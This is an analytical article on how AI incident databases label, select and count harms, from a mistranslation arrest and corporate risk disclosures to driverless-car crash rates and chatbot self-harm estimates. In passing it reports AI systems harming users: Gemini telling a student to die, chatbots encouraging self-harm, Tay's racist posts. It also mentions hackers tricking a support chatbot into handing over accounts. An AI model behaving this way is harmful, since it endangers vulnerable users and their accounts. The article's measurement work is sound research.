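In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photo of himself in front of a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning". According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”*, Facebook's automatic translation turned the words into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him. The case is Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), where it has 26 reports.

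| Scheme | What coders record | Labels for Incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Who suffered what harm, and its link to an AI system | The worker; loss of liberty, probably as a civil-liberties violation; Facebook's translation system |
| GMF | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical causes of failure | Translation; neural network, distributional learning; distributional bias, limited training data |
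| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | The type of risk | False or misleading information |

The GMF labels come from Pittaras and McGregor's example. The other labels are an interpretation of the published definitions, and another coder could dispute them.

The framework from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, focuses on the person harmed. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates *tangible* harm, which is observable and verifiable, from *intangible* harm, which has no material or physical effect or is not directly observable. Incident 72 is difficult to classify because it may not meet CSET's requirement of a direct link between the harm and the AI system. The translation was wrong, but police officers decided to make the arrest and could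 have asked an Arabic speaker to check the translation first.

GMF annotators work from the system's purpose towards the cause of its failure. The reports state that Facebook was translating a post, so the annotators look up earlier translation failures, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". One report mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks, and another that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate. From this, experts infer that the system had too little training data. Such inferences are common, and annotators marked 51% of the labels in the first 41 incidents labelled under GMF as only "potential". GMF has no label for the arrest, so a mistranslation that harmed no one could receive the same labels.

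The MIT causal taxonomy lists the AI as the cause, which hides the police's role. Under the domain taxonomy, coders have to choose one type of risk, and at least three are defensible. The translation misled the police, which makes it false information. The police trusted it too much, which is overreliance. If the system works worse for speakers of Arabic dialects, the case also involves unequal performance across groups. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook for these categories supports the false information label, because it assigns wrong information that misled someone to that type. But a researcher who searched only for the overreliance label would then miss the case. A second field for other applicable risk types would prevent this.

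Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies hosted by the AIID had been applied to the whole database. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its labels can't show how harms have changed since. The MIT labels cover far more incidents because a language model assigns them.

### The MIT tracker's labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has labels for about 1,600 AIID incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version that used the language model Claude Sonnet. For each incident, the model first read and summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the causal and domain labels. It then rated the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool saved a short justification for every label and a rating of how reliable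 the labels could be, given the reports.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker now rates 13 categories of harm on five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Ten categories, including physical harm and financial loss, come from CSET's taxonomy, and the tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can cause several types of harm, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so readers of a chart can't tell a trivial financial loss from no loss, or from a loss that the reports didn't mention. Because the scale rates single incidents, it leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

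Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give. The tracker's makers now say the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. But the experts did not agree very well in a pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Two reviewers separately labelled ten incidents, and their weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. As in *Scheming in the wild*, the researchers also compared the models with the reviewers' consensus, a method that slightly favours the models.

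The pilot tested eight models. On the EU AI Act risk level, four of them agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. The researchers had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, study the errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, it agreed with the reviewers at least as well as they agreed with each other on every taxonomy tested. But the researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others. The researchers plan a larger study and a separate set of human-labelled incidents for checking future versions.

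Ten incidents are too few to estimate a coder's accuracy precisely. If a coder gets 9 out of 10 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. With 90 out of 100 right, the range narrows to 83% to 94%.

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that 5% of incidents fall into the EU AI Act's prohibited category. This figure depends on the label that was hardest for the models in the pilot, and RiskNet's model chose the correct EU risk level only 54% of the time. The tracker's finding that about half of incidents were intentional is safer to cite, because every model in the pilot easily exceeded the reviewers' agreement on the causal labels.

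### Which checks to make

Two people should label the same random sample separately, and the builder should calculate their agreement before they discuss their labels, because a discussion that settles every dispute will always bring agreement to 100%. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders independently labelled 150 of the 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for causes of failure, probably because news reports usually describe the harm in more detail than the cause.

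The second coder must not see the first coder's labels. Suppose two coders answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Working separately, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%

Suppose the second coder reviews 100 of the first coder's labels, 20 of which are wrong, and corrects only 5. Agreement is 95%, but only 85% of the final labels are right. The review improved the dataset, but the 95% mostly measures the second coder's willingness to accept existing labels. Pittaras and McGregor planned to show annotators other people's labels to encourage them to consider more points of view. Builders who do this should first collect a blind sample.

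If coders nearly always agree on the country and the date but often disagree on the cause, a single figure for overall agreement will still look good. Builders should report agreement for each label, and for important categories within it. Rare categories need extra records in the sample, because a category that makes up 2% of the dataset will appear only about twice in a random sample of 100 records.

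An "unknown" code also keeps coders from guessing. For example, the AI Incident Database entry on the punctured bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse uses "unknown" or "unclear" for the nature of the problem and the machine's level of autonomy.

Every label should come with a short quotation from the source. A program can check that the quotation appears in the source, which catches any that a language model has invented. But a real quotation may not support its label, as the entry on State v. Smith showed. Allmendinger and colleagues' model labelled the warehouse incident "lack of robustness" and quoted the source's statement that a machine "accidentally punctured" the can. The quotation shows what the machine did, but not whether the cause was a fault in the machine, a badly placed can or something else.

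Running a language model several times measures its consistency, not its accuracy. In the MIT pilot, each model labelled every incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, but it was clearly weak at labelling the EU AI Act risk level under the original instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%, but was among the best at rating severity. A model may misapply a definition in the same way every time. Comparing its labels with a second model's can expose some of these mistakes, but models with similar training may make the same ones, so builders still need people to check a sample.

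### DISC: comparing incidents with companies' warnings

Allmendinger and colleagues applied many of these checks in a study published in November 2026. Their dataset is the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC). US securities rules require companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, but many AI harms fall on people who are neither investors nor customers.

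The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 merged incidents. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a fixed 10% sample. The models had to support each label with an exact quotation and use "unknown" if they found none for fields such as the company involved. Opus 5.5 agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Agreement between the two models varied more:

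| Label | Kappa between the two models, over three runs |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider of the AI system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Type of victim | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose: the system, its use or wider society | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer of the AI system | 0.66–0.84 |

The score of 0.92 is strong evidence that the labels are usable, but it comes from one human coder, so it doesn't show how well two people would have agreed. A sample of 100 is also too small to test the model separately on each of the 24 risk types.

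The deployer label matters because it helps determine whose filings the researchers compare with the incident. The AIID and DISC also define "deployer" differently. When hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts, the AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. DISC lists only Meta, because the hackers exploited a system that Meta was running.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and extracted every sentence that mentioned AI, along with the sentences on either side. Opus 5.5 labelled these passages with the same 24 risk types. A human coder labelled a random sample of 100 passages blind, and the two sets of labels matched closely (kappa of 0.89). In the sections where companies list their risks, 2,367 of 7,495 passages named an AI harm.

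For each incident, the researchers then checked whether the company's filings already named that type of risk when the harm began, and whether its next regular filing did. They also counted an incident as disclosed afterwards if the company reported it in a separate filing. If several companies were involved, a disclosure by one was enough. For 1,901 incidents, a company had the necessary filings both before and after:

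| Risk type disclosed before | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In one incident in the first row, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die in November 2024. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of "harmful content" in its filing. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. This incident is in the last row because Alphabet did not list that type of risk in its filings before or after it.

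Allmendinger and colleagues describe the risk types in the last row as "never disclosed", but the test covers only the filings around each incident. A company that added the warning two years later would still be in that row. Companies in that row also didn't necessarily break the law, since a harm can be serious for its victims but too small to matter to investors in a very large company.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of *system failures*, in which a system malfunctions, gives wrong information or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of *social system harms*, such as damage to public debate or the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms to society cost companies little because they rarely give any one person grounds to sue. They acknowledge that they have no data on costs, and that companies may instead be failing to disclose risks that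 do matter financially.

The gap could also have arisen because companies list more risks of some types than others, regardless of their own incidents. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms had prior disclosure, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. General disclosure habits could therefore account for most of the result for system failures, but not for the near-absence of prior disclosure of social system harms.

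### How the labels change the answer

The finding that half of the incidents involved a type of risk the company had not disclosed depends on how finely the researchers divided risks into types. They repeated the comparison twice, once using the MIT repository's seven broad domains and once counting a company as having disclosed the risk if it had named any AI harm.

| What counts as disclosure | All incidents undisclosed | System failures undisclosed | Social system harms undisclosed |
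|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk in the same one of seven domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The Turkish case shows how this happens. Under the 24 types, it counts as damage to the information ecosystem, which Alphabet had not disclosed. With the seven broader domains, it falls under misinformation, which also includes false or misleading information. Alphabet had warned of "inaccuracies", so the incident would count as disclosed, even though that warning does not cover newspapers losing their readers.

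Allmendinger and colleagues argue for using the 24 types because the seven domains mix harms that companies treat very differently. That seems right for their question. They also conclude that their finding holds with coarser categories. Its direction does hold, but the gap between social system harms and system failures shrinks from 65 percentage points with the 24 types to 25 with the seven domains, and to 13 if any AI harm counts.

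A stricter rule that counted only specific warnings would instead raise the undisclosed share. Two language models reviewed 94 of the incidents whose risk type companies had disclosed both before and after. Each model found that the filing described the relevant kind of harm in 89 cases, but one found that it did so for the same kind of AI system or use in only 46 cases, and the other in 51. Most of the rest relied on general statements, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as a warning about Bing Chat making things up. If the sample is representative, the stricter rule would move roughly 390 to 430 of the 845 incidents to the undisclosed group, raising the undisclosed share to a little over 70%.

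The same incidents and filings can therefore support figures from 26% to more than 70%. In half of the incidents, the company's filings did not name the type of risk involved. It would be wrong to cite this as "companies failed to mention AI risks in half of cases", because the figure for that claim is 26%.

Even a rule for close cases can affect the result. Under the DISC codebook, a fake political video counts as disinformation if a campaign, a state or another identified political group made or spread it. If nobody knows who was behind a single fake, it counts as false or misleading information. Companies failed to disclose the risk type for 97% of disinformation incidents, but for well under half of incidents involving false or misleading information. Identifying who made the video could therefore change an incident from disclosed to undisclosed, even if the video and the company's filings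 stayed the same.

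## Finding out which incidents a dataset misses

Even accurate labels describe only the incidents that reached the dataset. If some kinds of incident are far more likely to be included than others, the dataset has *selection bias*, a systematic difference between the events it contains and the events that happened. Researchers can't list the missing incidents, but they can work out where incidents tend to be left out and measure some of the gaps.

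### Six stages between an event and a record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six stages an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone has to notice the harm (*detection*) and recognise that an AI system contributed to it (*attribution*). A record of the incident has to exist and survive (*recording*), then reach somebody who reports it (*disclosure*). The database has to pick up the report (*capture*), and the incident has to fit the database's definition (*scope*).

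Microsoft's chatbot Tay passed all six easily. In 2016, within a day of its launch, it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. The harm was public, and Tay was known to be an AI system. Users' screenshots preserved the messages, and journalists wrote about them. Microsoft also published a blog post. It was one of the few official responses that *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found in its study of 962 incidents from the AIID, where Tay is Incident 6.

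The framework's contrasting example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each rejected applicant sees only one ordinary refusal, so somebody would have to compare many applicants to detect the pattern. Applicants may also blame the bank's staff or their own finances. The bank may hold logs, but it could delete them when it replaces the model. No applicant can afford to sue, and the bank has no reason to publicise the problem. If a local newspaper runs a story, somebody who reads the language still has to find and submit it. Even then, an AIID editor might file it as an issue rather than an incident, because it describes a statistical disparity without an identifiable event.

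Losses compound across the stages. If 80% of the events that reach each stage pass it, only 26% (0.8⁶) pass all six. The table compares the two kinds of case using invented percentages. Each percentage is the share of events reaching a stage that pass it.

| Stage | Dramatic chatbot failure | Slow credit-scoring harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 50% |
| Attribution | 95% | 50% |
| Recording | 95% | 70% |
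| Disclosure | 90% | 40% |
| Capture | 80% | 40% |
| Scope | 95% | 60% |
| All six | 59% | 1.7% |

If 1,000 events of each kind happened, the database would contain about 586 chatbot failures and 17 credit-scoring cases. A reader could wrongly conclude that chatbot failures are 35 times as common. Better searching would help only a little. Most credit-scoring cases are never reported, so even finding every report would raise the 17 to only 42.

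### What journalists find newsworthy

Richards and colleagues note that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and its interests change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a study on the AIID's blog, grouped the database's reports by their wording and tracked how the groups changed over time. From 2015 to 2018, reports on robots and self-driving cars formed some of the most prominent groups. Reports on robots then declined, while those on self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019 the emphasis had moved to broader social effects, such as those of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. Generative AI became a major subject in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

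Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot reports as a shift in journalists' attention. That is plausible, but they had no independent count of robot accidents. Fewer accidents, or a change in what contributors chose to submit, could also have caused the decline.

The AIID also took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection. Someone charting the reports without knowing this might conclude that AI became safer that year.

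Aviation offers firmer evidence on news attention because researchers can compare coverage with official accident records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research by van der Meer and colleagues, who found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while these accidents became rarer. A dataset built from news could therefore show incidents increasing when they were actually decreasing.

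### Language and country

The AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to Richards and colleagues. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that 424 of AIAAIC's incidents, or 46.9%, were in the United States. This could be partly because American companies develop many AI systems and Americans use them heavily. The true American share of incidents is unknown, so researchers can't tell how much AIAAIC over-represents American cases, if at all.

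Disaster researchers avoid this problem by comparing the news with outside records. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news about landslides with an international disaster database and a global map of landslide hazards. Relative to these records, the news focused more on high-income countries. It over-reported southern and western Europe and under-reported South-East Asia.

*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding by Eisensee and Strömberg that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to receive the same coverage in the American media. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents, which differ from disasters in many ways. But the same news organisations cover both, so a researcher should expect some regional bias unless there is evidence against it.

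A dataset of English-language news is therefore weak evidence that a kind of harm is rare in, say, Indonesia, though it is better evidence that the harm exists in the countries where the dataset records it.

### Famous companies

Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36) and Google (28) were the most frequent deployers in the AIID data used by *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Richards and colleagues listed 16 large technology companies and found that at least one of them was a developer or deployer in 35% of incidents.

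Some of this concentration is probably real, since a company with billions of users has more opportunities to cause harm. But editors are also more likely to accept a story about a famous company, and readers are more likely to recognise that AI was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues, who matched incidents to companies' filings, warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents in their matched sample, but that sample includes only companies that file with the US securities regulator, so it exaggerates the concentration among AI incidents in general.

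In 9.4% of the AIID's incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. The other incidents with neither party known made up only about 2% of the database. One likely explanation is that, apart from deepfakes, harms from unidentified systems rarely enter the database. A fake video can itself show that someone used AI, whereas a wrongly refused loan does not. Another explanation is that editors can usually identify at least one party when they research a case.

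### Diffuse harm and the study of labour

A car crash has a date, a place and a victim, but when software gradually makes a job harder or worse paid, there may be no single day on which it becomes news. Among Allmendinger and colleagues' matched incidents, 1,107 arose from a system's own output or behaviour, but only 315 arose in wider systems such as the labour market or the information environment. These numbers fit the expected bias towards sudden events but don't prove it, because nobody knows what the right proportion would be.

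*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined how well two databases cover harm to workers. One of them, AIM, labels incidents by the people affected, so Ledford searched it for incidents labelled "workers" in the United States, dated from January 2023 to 1 August 2024. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

The AIID had no such label. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing", "scheduling" and "workplace", which matched 126 incidents. After reading those reports, Ledford kept 57 incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put their well-being at risk.

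It would be wrong to conclude that AIM contains ten times as many labour harms as the AIID, because the two figures measure different things:

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 600 | 57 |
| Period | January 2023 to August 2024 | All years in the database |
| Country | United States | No country filter |
| Who decided | AIM's automatic label | Ledford, after a keyword search |
| Possible future harm | Included | Excluded if purely speculative |

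AIM had marked 35% of the 600 as future threats, leaving about 390. AIM's "workers" label also includes people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure from their employers. Ledford excluded incidents about the internal management of AI companies from the AIID set.

Keyword searches can also miss cases that are already in a database. All six incidents found with "scheduling" concerned labour, but they were a small part of the 57 labour incidents identified. "Compensation" found 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant, partly because the word also appears in stories about settlements with consumers. Fewer than a third of the 533 reports attached to the 57 incidents matched any of the search terms, so an incident with one report was easier to miss than one with ten. The AIID probably contained more than 57 labour incidents, but the study doesn't show how many more.

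Ledford also suspects that AIM over-represents the entertainment industry. Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage, whether or not actors and writers were more exposed to harm than other workers. 70% of the incidents affecting workers in arts, entertainment and recreation were future threats. A policymaker who ranked industries by these counts would partly be measuring how well their workers can attract press coverage.

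### Active contributors and silent companies

Richards and colleagues found that most contributors to the AIID submit one report, while a handful submit hundreds. The most active are current or former editors.

A few people's interests can therefore shape what the database seems to show. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that this focus could reflect sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. In 2026, the AIID added a batch of older cases from Kosovo, which shows the same effect for a country.

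Companies could fill some of the gaps, but disclosing an incident can lead to lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Since 2023, the AIID has tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 tagged reports and found only five official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer. Most of the others contained reactions from victims, politicians and other parties, or comments that companies gave when journalists asked. The public already knew about all of these incidents, so companies are probably even less likely to disclose ones that nobody has noticed.

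Individuals can have similar motives. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews with pilots operating in Greece, who gave fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons not to report incidents. An engineer who notices that a model has been rejecting the wrong applicants may have the same fears. Governments also keep some cases secret, for instance when terrorism is involved.

### What the overlap between databases reveals

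Comparing two databases that cover the same subject can reveal incidents that each one misses. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AIAAIC and the AIID as they stood in June 2026. They found 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title. Only six of the 30 different incidents (20 + 16 − 6), or 20%, were in both groups.

A researcher who used only the AIID would have missed 14 of the 30 events, and one who used only AIAAIC would have missed 10, which is a good reason to search more than one database. These counts don't reliably measure how much the databases differ, because the comparison depends on titles. If an event's title includes "agent" in AIAAIC but "coding tool" in the AIID, the event may count as missing from one database even though it is in both.

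Overlap is no evidence of completeness when one collection takes its incidents from the other, as the MIT tracker does from the AIID.

### Estimating the events in neither database

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked. If the share is small, the lake must hold many fish that nobody has caught.

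In the comparison of agent-related titles, the AIID contained six of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also contained 30% of all such events, its 16 incidents would be 30% of the total:

estimated total = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

The two databases would then have missed about 23 events between them, in addition to the 30 they contain.

This figure is only an illustration. One problem is that it rests on six matches. With five matches the estimate would be 64, and with eight it would be 40. A version of the formula designed for small samples gives about 50, with a 95% range from roughly the 30 events already seen to just over 70. This range accounts only for the effect of chance.

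A larger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an event in one is no more likely to be in the other. AIAAIC and the AIID both depend on the press. Suppose 60 events reached the press, 15 of them famous, and each database included 80% of the famous ones and 20% of the rest. Each would contain 21 events, and they would share about 11. The formula would give a total of about 39 instead of 60, because the famous events increase the overlap.

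Both totals also leave out every event that never reached the press. Whether there were 40 such events or 10,000, the estimate would still be about 39, because neither database could contain them. At best, capture–recapture estimates the number of events that had some chance of entering both lists, which excludes the credit-scoring case that nobody detected.

Other errors push the estimate up. Differences in titles can hide a match, and AIAAIC accepts controversies that the AIID's definition excludes, so some events could never be in both. A wider search by Wang and colleagues, which also used product names and tags, retrieved 979 records from the two databases but found only 29 duplicates. Applying the formula to those figures gives more than 7,000 events, nearly twice the number of records the two databases hold on all subjects. The small overlap more likely means that the search retrieved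 different kinds of records from each database, or that some duplicates went unnoticed.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* planned a capture–recapture estimate that would compare the corpus with two independent lists of air accidents. It abandoned the plan because the corpus had by then absorbed both lists, so the comparison would have measured part of the corpus against itself. More elaborate statistics can adjust for some dependence between separate lists, but they can't make a list independent of a dataset that contains it. Pooling AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC creates the same problem, because none of the three can then serve as an outside check on the combined dataset.

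### Better checks

Mandatory records are the best outside check where they exist. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to the road safety regulator, which publishes the data. A researcher could draw a random sample of these crashes and look for each one in the AIID. As an invented example, suppose the sample has 20 fatal crashes and 180 others, and the AIID contains 12 of the fatal ones and 9 of the others. Its recall would be 60% for fatal crashes and 5% for the rest. A real study could also test whether the AIID is more likely to include Tesla crashes than equally severe crashes involving less famous companies.

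The result would apply only to crashes. Most kinds of AI harm have no public record of mandatory reports, and the reports that the EU and California now require from some developers do not have to be published. Records can also be incomplete where the law requires them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites an industry review of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023. Only 57% had a published final report, although an international convention requires one.

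A dataset's builder can test for language bias by choosing one country, one type of harm and a fixed period, and asking someone who knows the country to search its newspapers, court decisions and regulators' notices in the local language. The share of those cases that the dataset already contains is a rough measure of its coverage there. This share will probably be too high, because local newspapers have biases of their own. Searching with translated English keywords is a poor substitute, because journalists in another language may use a product's name or a general word for "system" where English reports have "AI".

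Builders should also remove one source at a time and recalculate their main results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* has 1,331 incidents involving children, but only 188 would remain without those from AIM. A finding that disappears in those 188 may depend on how AIM selects news. In the Agent Incident Registry, removing a single security researcher's website noticeably changed the share of records with realized harm. Builders can do the same with their most active contributors. A result that survives these tests could still be wrong if all the sources share the same bias.

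A search can miss relevant cases even within a database, and researchers can easily estimate how many by checking a sample of the records it did not retrieve. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 relevant records. Their final collection had 695, which is a recall of roughly 75%. All 23 fit the existing categories, which supports using the collection to describe types of failure, but a count based on it would be about a quarter too low.

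Builders should check their own software for errors before they attribute a gap to press coverage. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, the number of occurrences assigned to the United States falls from 45,305 in the 1970s to 536 in the 2010s. This is because the corpus switched to a newer feed of official data in 2008, and the program that reads the feed leaves the country field empty.

Some harms are too private or too thinly spread for any of these searches to find. For these, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. In the credit-scoring example, a regulator could ask lenders for their refusal rates by postcode, along with applicants' incomes and repayment histories. These data could reveal a pattern that no single applicant can see.

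## Turning counts into rates and trends

The AIID's yearly total is one of the most widely quoted figures about AI harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports 149 for 2023 and treats the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can assure its safety, which may be true but can't be established from the counts alone.

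Claims about trends also spread quickly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes an AIID blog post from 2026 that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Three reasons a count can rise

The number of incidents in a dataset is the product of three things:

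recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

*Exposure* is the amount of use or contact in which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The share recorded is what remains after the six stages of selection, from detection to scope. The AIID's count rose 2.43-fold between 2023 and 2025, and very different histories could produce that figure:

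| Explanation | Exposure | Harm per use | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | × 2.43 | Unchanged | Unchanged | × 2.43 |
| More harm per use | Unchanged | × 2.43 | Unchanged | × 2.43 |
| More reporting | Unchanged | Unchanged | × 2.43 | × 2.43 |
| A mixture | × 3 | × 0.6 | × 1.35 | × 2.43 |

In the last row, AI becomes 40% safer per use while the count more than doubles. At least some of the increase in actual counts probably comes from more reporting. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton attributes part of the increase to greater media scrutiny.

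### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with good records of both harm and exposure. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues use the mandatory US crash reports, which show 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. But the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

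The mileage is less certain than the crash count. Published mileage totals for the industry end in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator. They used the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of industry mileage, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher one about 7.5. The crash rate falls with either share, but the exact size of the drop is unknown.

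California's records allow a direct test of whether news-based counts follow official ones. Companies that test driverless cars there must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the reported collisions with the AIID's driverless-car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, didn't produce a statistically significant match. A method for detecting abrupt changes found five in the official series and three in the AIID's. Two of the AIID's changes coincided with official ones.

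The comparison is imperfect because the AIID series appears to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's records would not cover. The series also has at most four incidents a month, so chance alone would make any relationship hard to detect. Still, the result does not support reading a change in the AIID's count as a change in the number of crashes.

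The same study found that the AIID's incident count was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to decline. It concluded that growing deployment explains the number of incidents. But a decline of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

### Separating harm from exposure

Most AI systems have no equivalent of the mileage report. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for these harder cases, borrowed from the study of disease. It begins with a *monitoring question* in four parts, which they abbreviate as SORT. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

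| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

A researcher asking how many teenagers died after talking to a chatbot would need data on a different subject and a different risk event, and could find a different trend.

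The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The final verdict is only as reliable as the weaker of these two estimates. The best evidence for either is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those don't provide enough evidence, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

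If both trends are clear enough, they place the harm in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

These labels give the direction of change but not its size. A harm can be labeled "mitigating" even as the number of victims grows, if use grows faster than the system improves. The label also doesn't show that a safeguard caused the improvement.

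### Chatbots and self-harm

The number of records matching the example question rose steeply in both the AIID and AIM, but the raw counts overstate the number of individual cases. After cleaning, AIM's 77 matches for 2025 came down to three individual cases, compared with one for 2024. The AIID's 12 matches for 2025 included six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories.

AIM's four cases are too few to show a trend. If the true rate had been the same in both years, there would still be a 31% chance of at least three of the four falling in the second year. The databases establish a minimum number of harms, but most harmful conversations never reach the news.

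Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimate from company figures, surveys and web traffic:

| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly US chatbot users | 34 million in January | 243 million in December |
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Assumed share with a harmful response | 60% | 60% until July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
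| Harmful conversations | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold and exposure rose threefold, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper prints this division inverted, as 3/1.7, but the answer is right. The verdict is "mitigating", with medium confidence.

The estimate depends on many assumptions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to every week of both years and to every other chatbot. They count one conversation per affected user per week, fill in missing months by assuming steady growth, and assume that 18% of users are American. They also assume that other chatbots respond as ChatGPT's default model does. That last assumption is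 doubtful for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and often designed to agree with their users.

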